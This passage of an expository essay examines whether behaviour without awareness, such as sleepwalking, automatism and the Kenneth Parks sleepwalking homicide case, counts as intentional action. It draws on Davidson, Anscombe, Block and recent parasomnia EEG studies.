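# Intentional action without awareness: sleepwalking, automatic behaviour and neurological cases

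## What counts as acting intentionally and what counts as being unaware

People sometimes do complicated, purposeful things without being aware of doing them or of what guides them. Sleepwalkers get up and go about the house. Some patients with brain damage respond correctly to objects they report not seeing, and others have a hand that acts against their wishes. Philosophers, neurologists and courts have had to decide whether such behaviour is intentional action, and their answers bear on whether a person needs conscious experience in order to act, an old question in the philosophy of mind.

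In the most familiar case, a healthy woman drives home from work, parks, and realises at her front door that she remembers nothing of the last twenty minutes. She stopped at the lights and took the right turnings, but it is unclear whether she did so intentionally and what she was unaware of. She may have had no experience of the road, experienced it without attending to it, or attended to it well enough and then forgotten it. "Unaware" can mean any of these, and "intentional" is almost as ambiguous.

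### The causal theory

A person's arm may go up because they raise it or because somebody else lifts their wrist. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to distinguish acting from having something happen to one. The most influential account of the difference, by the American philosopher Davidson (2001), is based on what causes the movement. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection that opens with his 1963 paper on the subject, he argues that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing whim) and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together the primary reason, and holds that it causes the action.

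Davidson holds that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action, because a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose the driver would like to see her mother, but turns into her mother's street only because the main road is closed. Her wish to see her mother is a reason to turn there, but she does not turn for that reason.

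Davidson gave the standard example of an act that is both intentional and unintentional. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, so the action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others.

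A man may spill his coffee on purpose. He may also empty his cup on purpose, believing that it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is still something he does, though not intentionally. Or someone may jog his hand, in which case the spill is not his action. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if what he does is intentional under at least one description. Whether an event is someone's action therefore doesn't depend on how it is described, but whether it was intentional does. The forgetful driver may have driven home intentionally without intentionally passing the new bakery.

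The account so far does not require agents to be aware of the belief and the desire. Davidson denies that people deliberate whenever they act. They only need attitudes from which they could have reasoned their way to the action, if they had been aware of those attitudes and had the time. On the usual reading of the theory, an event's causal history alone makes it an action. The theory therefore allows, at least in principle, that someone could act intentionally with no idea what he is doing.

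The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard version, in which behaviour is intentional when the right mental states cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude a persistent set of counterexamples known as deviant causal chains. Davidson takes one from the philosopher Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted his enemy dead and this desire led to the death, yet it seems wrong to say that he killed his enemy intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that events must also roughly follow the agent's plan, from trigger to bullet to wound.

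That may solve the case of the pigs, but it does not help with Davidson's own example, in which the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire fit the movement exactly and caused it, but he never chose to let go. Adding a desire to loosen his hold only raises the same question about how that desire caused the movement. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause an action, although he continued to think that reasons are causes. Many later causal theorists have held that intentions continue to guide the movement once it is under way.

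The gap makes the theory hard to apply to sleepwalkers. Suppose a sleepwalker does something at night that he had half wished to do during the day. The match between his wish and his act does little to show that he acted intentionally, and even a causal link between them would not be enough.

### Anscombe's question

In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) proposed that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies, the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Because that sense is easy to define circularly, she explained it through the answers people give. In the examples listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, a person who answers "to end the war" or "out of curiosity" accepts the question. So does someone who answers "for no particular reason", because they grant that it made sense to ask for a reason. A person refuses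 the question by answering "I did not know I was doing that", or by answering that they only found out what they were doing by watching themselves.

Anscombe, like Davidson after her, held that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. In her best-known example, a man working a pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, clicking out a rhythm and perhaps casting an odd shadow on the rock behind him. He can say why he is pumping, but if asked why he is making that shadow, he may well say that he didn't know he was.

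The test relies on the claim that people can say what they are doing without looking. Anscombe called this knowledge without observation, and she did not think that it was enough on its own to make a movement intentional. For example, when a person's leg jerks as he falls asleep, he knows without looking that it has moved, but he does not know the cause in this way, and the jerk is involuntary. In contrast, Anscombe compared knowledge of one's intentional actions to the knowledge of a man who directs a building project by giving every order, without seeing the site. If all goes well, he knows what the builders have done because he ordered it.

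On the strictest view, a person who does something intentionally must know that he is doing it. Davidson offers a counterexample in which a man writing through a stack of carbon paper may be intentionally making ten copies without knowing that he is. He knows only that he is trying. He does know that he is writing, however, and Davidson tentatively adds that an agent must know what he is doing under some description. This puts Davidson closer to Anscombe on this point than their reputations suggest. But a causal theorist could drop the knowledge requirement and still have a theory of action, while Anscombe could not, because she takes this kind of knowledge to be part of what intentional action is.

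A driver who reaches her front door with no memory of the journey might still have answered "I'm going home" without hesitation if asked at the traffic lights. When she later says that she remembers nothing, she is not refusing Anscombe's question "Why?", because forgetting an action is different from not having known about it at the time. Anyone who applies the test after the event has to establish which of the two the person is reporting.

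According to the 2023 volume *Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Action*, causalism remains the predominant view among analytic philosophers of action, though Anscombe's has had a recent revival. Some behaviour seems to fit neither account. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a cat pouncing on a mouse and an infant reaching for a toy are pursuing goals, though it would be a stretch to credit either with practical reasoning. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that taking human intentional action as the starting point makes these more elementary forms of agency hard to explain. Behaviour can therefore be purposive, and more than a reflex, without being intentional action.

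### Two meanings of "conscious"

In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Block (1995) argued that the word "consciousness" conflates at least two things. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone is in pain or tastes coffee. Block concedes that he cannot define this without circularity and can only point to it. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

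Block describes how experience and access could occur separately. He asks the reader to imagine being deep in conversation and noticing at noon that a pneumatic drill has been pounding outside for some time. On his account, the listener experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon. The driver may likewise have experienced the road without having access to it. For access without experience, Block had to invent a patient to whom facts about objects he cannot see simply occur, much as some people just know what time it is.

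"Consciousness" can mean access to information or experience, and the distinction affects what we can infer from behaviour during seizures. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described epileptic patients who kept walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, mechanically and reportedly with no consciousness at all. The philosopher John Searle inferred that consciousness must supply the flexibility and creativity these patients had lost. Block replies that arguments of this type switch between the two meanings. Losing access to information may by itself explain why the patients' behaviour was so rigid. It remains an open question what the loss of experience contributed, if they did lose it.

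Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, treat experience and access as each necessary for consciousness, so that anything lacking either one counts as unconscious processing. On their view, if the sound of the drill was not accessed at all, nobody was conscious of it. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, objects that this settles by definition whether experience can occur without access, which ought to be an empirical question. That objection seems right. Both sides accept that the two concepts differ, and the cases of unaware action depend only on that difference.

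Another confusion concerns who or what is unaware. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, to pick up a cup, the motor system has to choose one of many suitable sequences of joint movements, then extend the elbow, carry the arm forward and shape the grip. People are not aware of making this choice, but they still pick up cups intentionally. The choice is made at the subpersonal level, by a mechanism that is part of the person, while picking up the cup is something the whole agent does, at the personal level. Davidson makes a similar point about shoelaces: someone tying them may be unable to describe how his fingers move, but he knows that he is moving them in just the way the job requires. The opposite mistake, also common, is to infer that a person has an aim because a mechanism steers their hand accurately to a target.

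### Five ways of being unaware

A person may be unaware in the sense of having no experience at all. Dreamless sleep and coma are the usual examples, and the seizures in Penfield's reports would be another if the reports are right. *Concepts and definitions of consciousness* distinguishes being conscious, as opposed to asleep or anaesthetised, from being conscious of some particular thing. Someone who is not awake in the ordinary sense can still have experiences of a kind, as dreamers do. A total lack of experience is the form of unawareness that most strongly challenges the idea that action needs experience, and it is also the hardest to establish.

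A much narrower kind of unawareness is having no experience of the stimulus that guides a movement. The patient is awake, follows instructions and knows that he is pointing or guessing, but he reports no experience of the thing he points at. He can still answer Anscombe's question "Why?" ("you asked me to guess"), so his pointing can be intentional even if nothing he experiences explains why it lands where it does.

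In other cases, people do not notice the movement itself. Drivers change gear, and people jiggle a foot under the table, without attending to it. But as Block's drill example suggests, people may still experience what they do not attend to, so inattention alone does not show that they are unaware. The gear change may also be part of something the driver is doing knowingly under a broader description, such as driving home.

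Other people notice the movement but do not experience it as their own. They lack agentive experience, the ordinary sense of being the one who acts. A patient who sees her hand reach for something and disowns the reaching is conscious of the movement in both of Block's senses. But she learns what her hand is doing by observing it, as a bystander would, and Anscombe's test excludes actions known in that way.

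Lastly, someone may have an experience and forget it. A person who acted with full awareness and then lost the memory still acted with full awareness, but the possibility of forgetting makes much of the evidence from later reports unreliable. Someone could truthfully say "I remember nothing" after an hour without experience or after an hour of vivid experience that they forgot. Reports made at the time can also be wrong. Mudrik and colleagues mention experiments in which participants deny an experience while it is supposedly happening and later report that they had it, though they note that critics dispute what such results show.

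### Five questions to ask of a case

The questions below leave out whether the person was having experiences, because if experience were a criterion for intentional action, no case could show that intentional action can occur without it.

1. Is there a goal? Behaviour can look aimed at something when a stimulus merely sets it off. Experimenters who work with rats have a neat way of checking, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappetising. A rat that was pressing for the sake of the food stops. An overtrained rat carries on.

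2. Does the behaviour adjust to obstacles? Someone who walks round a chair that has been moved is using information about the room as it is now. Such adjustment is evidence of guidance, meaning control of a movement while it goes on. It does not show whether the guidance belongs to the person or to some mechanism in the person.

3. Does it fit the person's wider aims? A reason, on Davidson's account, shows an action as making sense in the light of what the agent believes and cares about. A bad fit counts against intentional action without ruling it out. Weak-willed people act against their own better judgement all the time, and Davidson insists that they do so intentionally.

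4. Does the person know what they are doing? This is Anscombe's question. "Know" has to mean knowledge in the access sense, something the person could say or reason from, because otherwise a demand for experience comes in by the back door. The knowledge also has to be there at the time, whatever the person can recall next morning.

5. Could they stop? The ability to hold back or break off a movement is one of the executive functions that recent work treats as central to control. It needs careful handling, though. A diver in mid-air cannot stop and is diving intentionally all the same. What counts is whether the person could have refrained at the start, or broken off while the movement still allowed it, if they had seen reason to.

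## What sleepwalkers do and what they experience

Sleepwalkers often have their eyes open and look awake. *Conscious experiences during non-rapid eye movement sleep parasomnias* (Castelnovo, Siclari and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than forty publications on what sleepwalkers do. Some talk or scream, point at things that are not there, run, eat, leave the house or even drive. They usually respond poorly to other people, and some don't notice pain. According to the review article *The bidirectional relationship between epilepsy and sleep*, an episode can last from a few seconds to half an hour, and some sleepwalkers respond to spoken commands or find their way around familiar places.

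Sleepwalkers often seem to have a goal, and they can adjust to what is around them. It is much harder to tell whether they know what they are doing, and for decades most sleep researchers thought that they experienced little or nothing.

### An incomplete awakening

Doctors class sleepwalking as a disorder of arousal, along with sleep terrors, in which the sleeper suddenly screams in fear, and confusional arousals, in which the sleeper looks around or acts in a muddled way without leaving the bed. Episodes begin when someone wakes incompletely from non-REM sleep, which is all sleep outside the rapid-eye-movement (REM) stage best known for vivid dreams. Most start in the deepest non-REM stage, N3, early in the night. Noise, stress and lack of sleep make them more likely.

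During N3, an electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded with electrodes on the scalp, shows large, slow waves of about four cycles a second or fewer, called delta activity. When a person wakes, faster rhythms, including beta activity, normally replace delta activity across the whole cortex. In a disorder of arousal, this change happens in only some regions.

Amacker, Veneruso and colleagues (2026), in *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias*, compared 84 of these partial awakenings in children and adults with 146 ordinary stirrings from deep sleep, in which the sleeper only turned over, scratched or straightened the bedclothes. Within fifteen seconds of the first movement in a partial awakening, delta activity had fallen over the middle and back of the cortex, including areas that control movement and process touch and space. Over the frontal areas,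 which help people plan and regulate their actions, it stayed higher than in undisturbed deep sleep. The pattern was largely the same in children and adults. Amacker and colleagues conclude that the arousal starts much as an ordinary one does but fails to spread to the front of the brain.

Valomon, De Cuntis and colleagues (2026), in *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes*, found that frontal delta activity during episodes was about equal to that of sleep rather than higher, but they saw a similar contrast between the front and back of the brain. Both groups also recorded more beta activity over the frontal areas than during sleep. Muscle movements can contaminate that signal, but it suggests that the front of the brain is not simply asleep while the back is awake.

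This physiology could explain how sleepwalkers move competently and still behave absurdly. Sleepwalkers may also need less attention to walk. When researchers at the University of Lancashire had people walk in virtual reality while counting backwards, only the non-sleepwalkers slowed down. The EEG recordings are weaker evidence that sleepwalkers cannot stop what they are doing, because the frontal areas have many functions and an EEG does not show which have failed.

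### Why sleepwalking came to seem unconscious

*Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2024) traces the view of sleepwalking as an "ambulatory automatism" to the 1960s. Anecdotes about dreaming sleepwalkers go back to the eighteenth century, but the first EEG recordings of sleepwalking showed that it arose from deep non-REM sleep. Researchers had recently discovered REM sleep and believed that deep non-REM sleep was largely dreamless, so they came to regard sleepwalking as automatic. Two small laboratory studies from 1966 seemed to confirm this, since the children in them remembered nothing, whether they woke straight after an episode or in the morning.

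Neither argument has held up well. People woken from deep non-REM sleep do sometimes report dreams, and evidence from children is a poor guide to adults. Castelnovo and her colleagues had earlier interviewed 20 children and 25 adults with disorders of arousal, and found that 20% of the children and 76% of the adults could recall an experience from at least one episode. In 1974, Fisher and colleagues questioned 12 people with sleep terrors immediately after their episodes and recorded an experience in 58% of cases.

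The official diagnostic criteria still reflect the older view, describing patients as having little or no dream imagery and partial or complete amnesia. Castelnovo and colleagues say that some doctors therefore withhold the diagnosis from patients who report vivid experiences. If they do, the patients they diagnose will seem less conscious than sleepwalkers really are.

### What patients report when they wake

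Memories of dreams fade quickly, so Cataldi and colleagues questioned patients as soon as an episode ended. They recruited 22 adults aged 18 to 36 with disorders of arousal, who first spent a night in the laboratory wearing 256 electrodes. Sleep loss and noise make episodes more frequent and more complex, so the experimenters later used both. The patients went 25 hours without sleep and then slept in the laboratory during the day. Once a patient had been in deep sleep for five minutes, the experimenters played a three-second tone every minute, each louder than the last, until one set off an episode or woke the patient fully.

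Three experts watched the videos independently. They all agreed that 75 of the 102 candidate events were genuine episodes, and 48 of these had started without a tone. After each episode, the experimenter called the patient by name over an intercom and asked what they had experienced just before. Patients who described nothing had to say whether they had experienced something they could no longer recall or had experienced nothing.

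The experimenters interviewed patients after 57 of the 75 episodes. Patients described an experience after 32 of them (56%), said they had experienced something but could not recall what after 14 (25%), and said they had experienced nothing after 11 (19%). The other 18 episodes had no interview, either because the experimenter failed to recognise the episode or because the patient fell asleep again too quickly to answer. If those who fell asleep were also the least conscious, the true share of episodes without experience is higher than 19%.

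In 25 of the 32 described experiences, the patient was part of a scenario, usually one involving danger. One patient had to save ladybirds from dying, and another had to find a baby daughter who had fallen off the bed. Some scenarios were more mundane, such as telling the experimenter how to fall asleep without making a sound. The other seven experiences were isolated images, such as cookies or a shower, or thoughts about taxes and bills.

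Valomon and colleagues used a similar procedure in Wisconsin, with more patients who talked in their sleep, and recorded 79 episodes in 20 patients. They distinguished simple confusional arousals, in which patients did little more than look around or lift their heads, from complex ones with purposeful movements. Patients reported an experience after 33% of the simple arousals and 61% of the complex ones. Six of the 79 episodes came from REM sleep and so were not disorders of arousal, and the paper's counts of the different types add up to 82, so these percentages are approximate.

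Some of the reports include a reason for what the patient did. One man propped himself up on his elbow, tapped his leg and said "Wow". He explained that he said it because somebody had wanted money from him and he didn't have it. In another episode, the same man yelled at someone to get out and threw his pillow. He then reported that he thought a child dressed in red had been sitting in the rocking chair. Several patients said a number aloud because they believed they were answering the experimenters' questionnaire.

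Patients reported an experience to Valomon and colleagues for 36 episodes, including episodes of sleep-talking. In 15 of these, they said they had been aware of their behaviour at the time. They may still have been badly wrong about where they were and who was there. A man who throws a pillow at an imaginary intruder, for example, has an experience and may know that he is trying to drive somebody away, but he does not know that he is alone in a laboratory bedroom.

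Siclari (2024), in *Consciousness in non-REM-parasomnia episodes*, found similar confusion when she interviewed 35 adult patients in depth about their past episodes. They described a dream scene in which they felt awake. Some saw their real surroundings accurately, while others misread them, for example by mistaking one person for another. In other episodes, patients hallucinated the whole scene. Of the 35 patients, 65% often had delusional thoughts and 77% often lacked insight into their state. But 36% said they often or always had episodes with little or no consciousness, in which they behaved largely automatically.

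People tend to describe their more memorable episodes in interviews of this kind. Three quarters of Siclari's patients said their episodes were often or always unpleasant, but the experts saw expressions of fear in only 23% of the episodes that Cataldi and colleagues recorded. In Valomon's study, only three reports were negative. Siclari also selected people who had at least one episode a week, so her percentages may not apply to people who rarely sleepwalk.

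### Whether the experience drives the behaviour

On Davidson's account, a reason that a sleepwalker dreams of is his reason for acting only if it causes what he does. As a first test, Cataldi and colleagues compared the 32 experiences that patients described with the videos. They found a clear match in 15 cases (47%), a partial match in four (13%) and no apparent match in 11 (34%). In two (6%), the report was incompatible with what the patient had done.

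The mismatches between what patients report and what they do count against the reports less than they seem to, because some experiences, such as thinking about taxes, do not produce any particular movement. Castelnovo and colleagues add that a patient may sometimes describe a dream from before the episode. They take the matches as evidence that patients are not simply making up stories in the confusion of waking. That seems fair, although a match does not show that the experience came before the behaviour.

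The dreamed experience may well not come before the movement at the start of an episode. Patients typically opened their eyes suddenly, looked around and seemed surprised, whether or not a tone had sounded. They did much the same in episodes after which they reported no experience. Patients described 18 experiences after episodes set off by a tone, and only two contained anything like the tone. Cataldi and colleagues tentatively suggest that a sudden arousal, which may occur without any noise, sets off both the movement and a sense of alarm. On this account, if the sleeper's brain is already in a state that supports dreaming, the sleeper interprets the alarm as danger, such as a falling ceiling or a missing child.

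If this is right, the first jerk upright is not something the sleeper does for a reason, even if he later says he sat up because the ceiling was coming down. But he may have a reason for what he does next. Castelnovo and colleagues note that new mothers often dream that their baby is in danger and search the bed for it. Such a mother wants to find her baby and believes it is lost in the bedclothes. If that belief keeps her searching, she has a reason of the kind Davidson describes, even though the belief is false. Her search could then be intentional when described as "looking for the baby" and unintentional when described as "pulling the blankets off the bed".

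The recordings are consistent with this division but don't establish it. Cataldi and colleagues found that episodes in which the behaviour clearly matched the report lasted 37 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for those without experience. Longer episodes also tended to include more complex and individual behaviour. These are correlations, however, and a longer episode may simply give raters more behaviour to match with a report.

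### Forgetting an experience and never having one

Researchers in the early studies of children could not tell whether a child had forgotten an experience or had never had one. Cataldi and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by comparing brain activity across their three kinds of report.

In the 20 seconds before the first movement, episodes in which patients described an experience showed less delta and more beta activity over the back of the brain than episodes with no experience. The same laboratory had earlier found a similar difference between dreaming and dreamless sleep in healthy people. Episodes in which patients had experienced something but could not recall what it was also showed this difference from those with no experience, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Episodes with recalled and forgotten content differed from each other in part of the right temporal lobe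 that includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Forgetting an experience and having none therefore seem to have different causes in the brain.

This is the best evidence so far that some episodes occur without experience, but it is far from conclusive. It comes from 11 episodes in seven patients. It also treats activity at the back of the brain as a sign of dreaming, a link researchers found by asking sleepers whether they had been dreaming. If some of those who said no had dreamed and completely forgotten it, the activity may partly reflect remembering a dream as well as having one.

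Immediate reports can also change within moments. One of Valomon's patients pushed something away, smiled and gave a thumbs-up. He first said he had experienced nothing, then began to remember something but was too confused to say what. Another first recalled nothing, then said he had been supposed to do something and had fallen asleep. In Cataldi's study, a man who had sat up with a frightened face reported only that he had turned over in bed.

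Behaviour also does not reliably show whether a sleepwalker is experiencing anything. Valomon and colleagues describe a man who seemed to be brushing something off his sheet and afterwards said he had thought there were a spider and crumbs on the bed. In a separate session, when he was catching up on lost sleep, he moved his arm the same way under the blanket but reported no experience on waking. He may have had a similar experience and forgotten it, or he may have made the movement without experiencing anything.

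Castelnovo and colleagues review another experiment, in which 19 patients practised a sequence of movements during the day. That night, one of them raised both arms during an episode as if to press imaginary buttons. The patient felt they had been dreaming but could not recall anything from the dream. An observer who did not know about the training would have had little reason to think the gesture was learned.

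Perhaps the most suggestive reports come from patients who wake mid-episode. Castelnovo and colleagues say that roughly a third of Siclari's patients often or always wake while doing something, or screaming, with no intention in mind. These patients have no answer to Anscombe's "Why?" even while still acting, which is better evidence that they had no intention than a blank memory the next morning. But waking might have erased the intention, much as it erases dreams.

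In her doctoral thesis, *Sleepy Brains, Dreamy Minds* (2026), Siclari concludes that consciousness, amnesia and disconnection from the surroundings vary in degree between patients and from one episode to the next. We therefore can't reliably infer what someone experienced on a particular night from their diagnosis or from what they remember of other nights.

There is even less evidence about children. Amacker and colleagues found that delta activity fell more slowly over parts of the back of the brain in children than in adults, which they note would fit with children being conscious less often during episodes. But their study compared brain activity, not reports of experience. Children are also less likely than adults to wake soon after an episode, so they have less chance to remember it.

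### Longer episodes

The episodes in Cataldi's study lasted 29 seconds on average, and all were shorter than two minutes. No patient left the bed, although the electrode cable was four metres long to allow it. Most episodes were brief confusional arousals, as in the study by Amacker and colleagues, where only one child tried to sleepwalk. Research on what sleepwalkers experience has so far included very little laboratory recording of actual walking.

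Patients reported experiences more often after complex arousals than after simple ones, but two related conditions provide evidence against the idea that people are usually conscious during long and elaborate episodes. People with sexsomnia engage in sexual behaviour while asleep, and people with sleep-related eating disorder prepare and eat food. Both activities can involve several steps in the right order, yet Castelnovo and colleagues report that experiences are rarer in these conditions than in ordinary sleepwalking. In one group of 17 patients with sexsomnia, only 18% could recall any experience. A patient in another group woke during sex wearing a condom that he did not remember putting on. These patients may have forgotten more than others do, and few researchers have looked into it. Longe, Omodan and colleagues (2022), in *Non-REM parasomnias*, found only 16 studies of dreamlike experience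 across all disorders of this type, with very little on either condition.

Cataldi and colleagues asked patients what they had experienced immediately before hearing their name. The answer may cover most of a 20-second episode, but it might cover only the end of a half-hour one, during which the person could have moved in and out of a dream several times. In 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law while apparently sleepwalking. Nobody was there to ask him what he was experiencing, and courts usually have to judge such cases from what the accused says long afterwards.

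## Whether Kenneth Parks acted intentionally when he killed while sleepwalking

According to the Canadian Supreme Court's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992), in the spring of 1987 Kenneth Parks was 23 and in debt from betting on horses. He had stolen some $30,000 from his employer, who found out in March and dismissed him. His wife's parents, Barbara Ann and Denis Woods, knew about this and supported him. His mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant". He was due at their house for supper on 24 May to discuss his problems and what he meant to do about them.

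In the small hours of that day, Parks drove 23 km to his parents-in-law's house, where they were asleep in bed. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, who survived. He then drove to a nearby police station and said, "I've just killed two people with my hands".

Edwardh (2004), one of Parks's defence lawyers, gives a fuller account of the night in *Sleepwalking as Non-Insane Automatism*. Parks fell asleep on his couch between one and two o'clock. Some time later he put on his shoes and jacket and went out, leaving the front door open, which he never did. He let himself into the Woodses' house with his own key, carrying a tyre iron from his car. Denis Woods woke with hands around his neck, called out to his wife and lost consciousness. The couple's children, upstairs, heard a woman screaming and then ape-like grunts. Someone ran up the stairs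 towards them and went back down. When Parks reached the police station at 4.45, both his hands were cut to the bone and tendons were severed.

Parks said at his trial that he had been sleepwalking. Five medical experts agreed, and the prosecution called nobody to contradict them. Several of his relatives walked or talked in their sleep or had other sleep problems. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, adds that two overnight recordings showed abnormal sleep. The jury acquitted Parks, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on the ground that he had not acted voluntarily. Philosophers who discuss the case generally assume the experts were right about the sleepwalking, but they disagree about whether Parks did anything intentionally.

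### The drive and the attack

The experts told the court that sleepwalkers cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. One testified that if Parks was sleepwalking, he could not have intended anything, understood what he was doing or stopped himself. Some of this testimony relied on physiology that now looks out of date. Frank Ervin, a neurologist and psychiatrist, said that in slow-wave sleep the cortex is effectively in a coma, and deeper, older parts of the brain move the sleepwalker more or less by reflex. In the later EEG recordings, parts of the cortex had begun to wake. This removes one reason for treating everything Parks did as a reflex, though it doesn't show what he was capable of.

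The drive seems to have had a goal, since Parks went to a particular house, in his own car, with the right key. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017), in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, point out that he must also have responded to the road, since he passed at least four sets of traffic lights and presumably met other cars. But nobody recorded how he drove, and Edwardh says the route was mostly motorway and normally took ten to fifteen minutes. He may have needed to do little more than keep to his lane and take a familiar exit, though even that required him to keep correcting his steering.

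Only the destination of Parks's drive fits what we know of his aims. He wanted to see his parents-in-law, but for supper, not before dawn with a tyre iron. It is harder to say whether he knew where he was going. At the hospital he was overheard asking himself, "How could I drive there and not know?" This suggests that he either had not known or had forgotten. It is also unclear whether he could have turned back. The expert who said he could not have stopped was relying on general beliefs about sleepwalkers, and nobody had tried to stop him on the road.

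The aim of the attack is less clear. Parks strangled one person and stabbed another five times, so he directed his movements at people and used the knife as a knife. He may also have changed course, if he was the one who turned back on the stairs, though nobody knows why. But he did not respond to his mother-in-law's screams as someone who understood them would have. The killing also went against his aims, since he was fond of her and depended on the couple's help.

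Parks knew something about the attack soon afterwards, because he told the police that he had stabbed and beaten his parents-in-law. He may have been aware of some of it as it happened, or he may have woken up with a knife in his hand and worked out the rest.

Parks's drive was more plausibly intentional than his attack. A person can do one thing intentionally and another unintentionally on the same night, so deciding whether the killing was intentional doesn't settle whether the drive was.

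### The possibility that he was dreaming

At the hospital, Parks muttered, among other things, "I had a dream", and then spoke of having a knife in his hand and killing them. Edwardh writes that Parks had no memory of a dream, and that he thought at the time that he might still be in a nightmare from which he would wake. If so, his remarks expressed his horror after the attack and are not evidence of what he experienced during it, even though they sound like a report of that experience.

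Parks could still have dreamed of danger, as many sleepwalkers do, and forgotten it. Suppose he dreamed he was struggling with an intruder. He would have wanted to fend the man off and believed that stabbing him would do it. If this belief and desire caused the stabbing in the right way, then on Davidson's account it was an intentional action under the description "fighting off an intruder" but unintentional under the description "killing my mother-in-law". Parks could also have answered Anscombe's question "Why?" during the attack. His excuse would then be that he did not know whom he was attacking, rather than that he had performed no action.

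A dream of this kind could not have completely replaced Parks's perception of his surroundings, because he had to see the real road to drive along it and find a real person to stab. He would have had to be like sleepwalkers who perceive the room they are in but badly misread what is happening there. The dream might also not have been his reason for the attack, since a sudden arousal could have set off the violence before he began to dream of danger.

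The Parks case is a poor test of whether action needs experience. If Parks was dreaming, he was having experiences, so his behaviour doesn't show that people can act without them. If he experienced nothing, we lose the most plausible explanation of how he could have had a reason to stab anyone, and it becomes more doubtful that the stabbing was an action. His drive to his in-laws' house would then be the more useful example, because it is easier to identify a goal in it.

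### Hart and Moore on unconscious movement

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Michael Moore defend views that imply Parks did not act at all. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci quote Hart as holding that when people are unconscious, their involuntary movements are not part of any action they think they are doing. Moore holds that without consciousness, the subpersonal mechanisms that move the body do not represent the person's will.

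Hart's criterion correctly classes a convulsion as involuntary. Someone who has a seizure while pouring tea takes himself to be pouring tea, and the jerk of his arm is no part of that. The criterion also works for Parks if he had no idea that he was doing anything. But if Parks dreamed of an intruder, he would have taken himself to be fighting, and the stabbing would have been part of the fight, so Hart's criterion would not count it as involuntary. Hart could add that agents must be right about their circumstances, but that would rule out too many actions. A man who is wide awake and shoots his son, mistaking him for a burglar, has certainly acted.

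If Parks was dreaming, whether Moore's claim covers him depends on what Moore means by consciousness. A dreamer is conscious if Moore means having experiences. But if he means being awake, he needs a further argument, because it isn't obvious why falling asleep should by itself turn a person's purposes into the workings of a mechanism.

### Why automatism excuses when habit does not

Much of what people do while fully awake also involves little thought. Levy and Bayne (2004), in *Doing without deliberation*, imagine a man who sees a stranger drop a fifty-dollar note and pockets it before he has time to think. Most of us would blame him. They ask why we should not also blame Parks, if neither man deliberated.

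Levy and Bayne think that the killing being out of character matters mainly as a sign that Parks lacked control. In their view, it is not enough to explain why he should be excused, since a sleepwalker with a history of violence would have the same excuse. A driver whose mind is elsewhere starts paying attention as soon as she meets something unexpected on the road, because she has remained ready to take over. A sleepwalker does not regain conscious control in this way when something frustrates him. He is left confused, and subpersonal mechanisms continue to guide what he does.

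This is a plausible account of the difference between automatic action and automatism, but it is hard to confirm in Parks's case. Levy and Bayne draw on a 1994 medical report by Broughton and others for the idea that sleepwalkers may become aggressive when something blocks an action already under way. According to Edwardh, Denis Woods was asleep until he felt hands around his neck, so his resistance did not provoke the attack. Barbara Woods may have confronted Parks first, but nobody knows.

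Levy and Bayne explain why Parks was not to blame without denying that he acted. They describe automatism as a form of agency and suggest that it may resemble dreaming in non-REM sleep, with the sleeper carrying out plans while barely aware of his surroundings or of what the plans amount to. On this view, Parks could have been dreaming, and a lack of control might not be the whole excuse, because a dreamer could direct his blows quite well but be mistaken about whom he is hitting.

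### Actions that bypass a person's values

Levy developed the argument further in his 2014 book *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*. According to Caruso's summary, Levy holds that people are responsible for an action only if they are conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong. By "conscious" he means something close to Block's access consciousness, and he leaves experience aside. He relies on the global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes conscious information available to many of its systems at once. He argues on this basis that only conscious information can interact with the whole range of a person's beliefs, commitments and goals.

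Without such information, Levy thinks, people follow "action scripts", learned chains of movements in which each step triggers the next, as when a driver changes gear. People following a script can respond to the cues they learned it with, but not to much else. He describes a woman who took the sleeping drug zolpidem and later had no memory of getting out of bed, logging on to her email and sending three messages in six minutes to invite friends to dinner and drinks.

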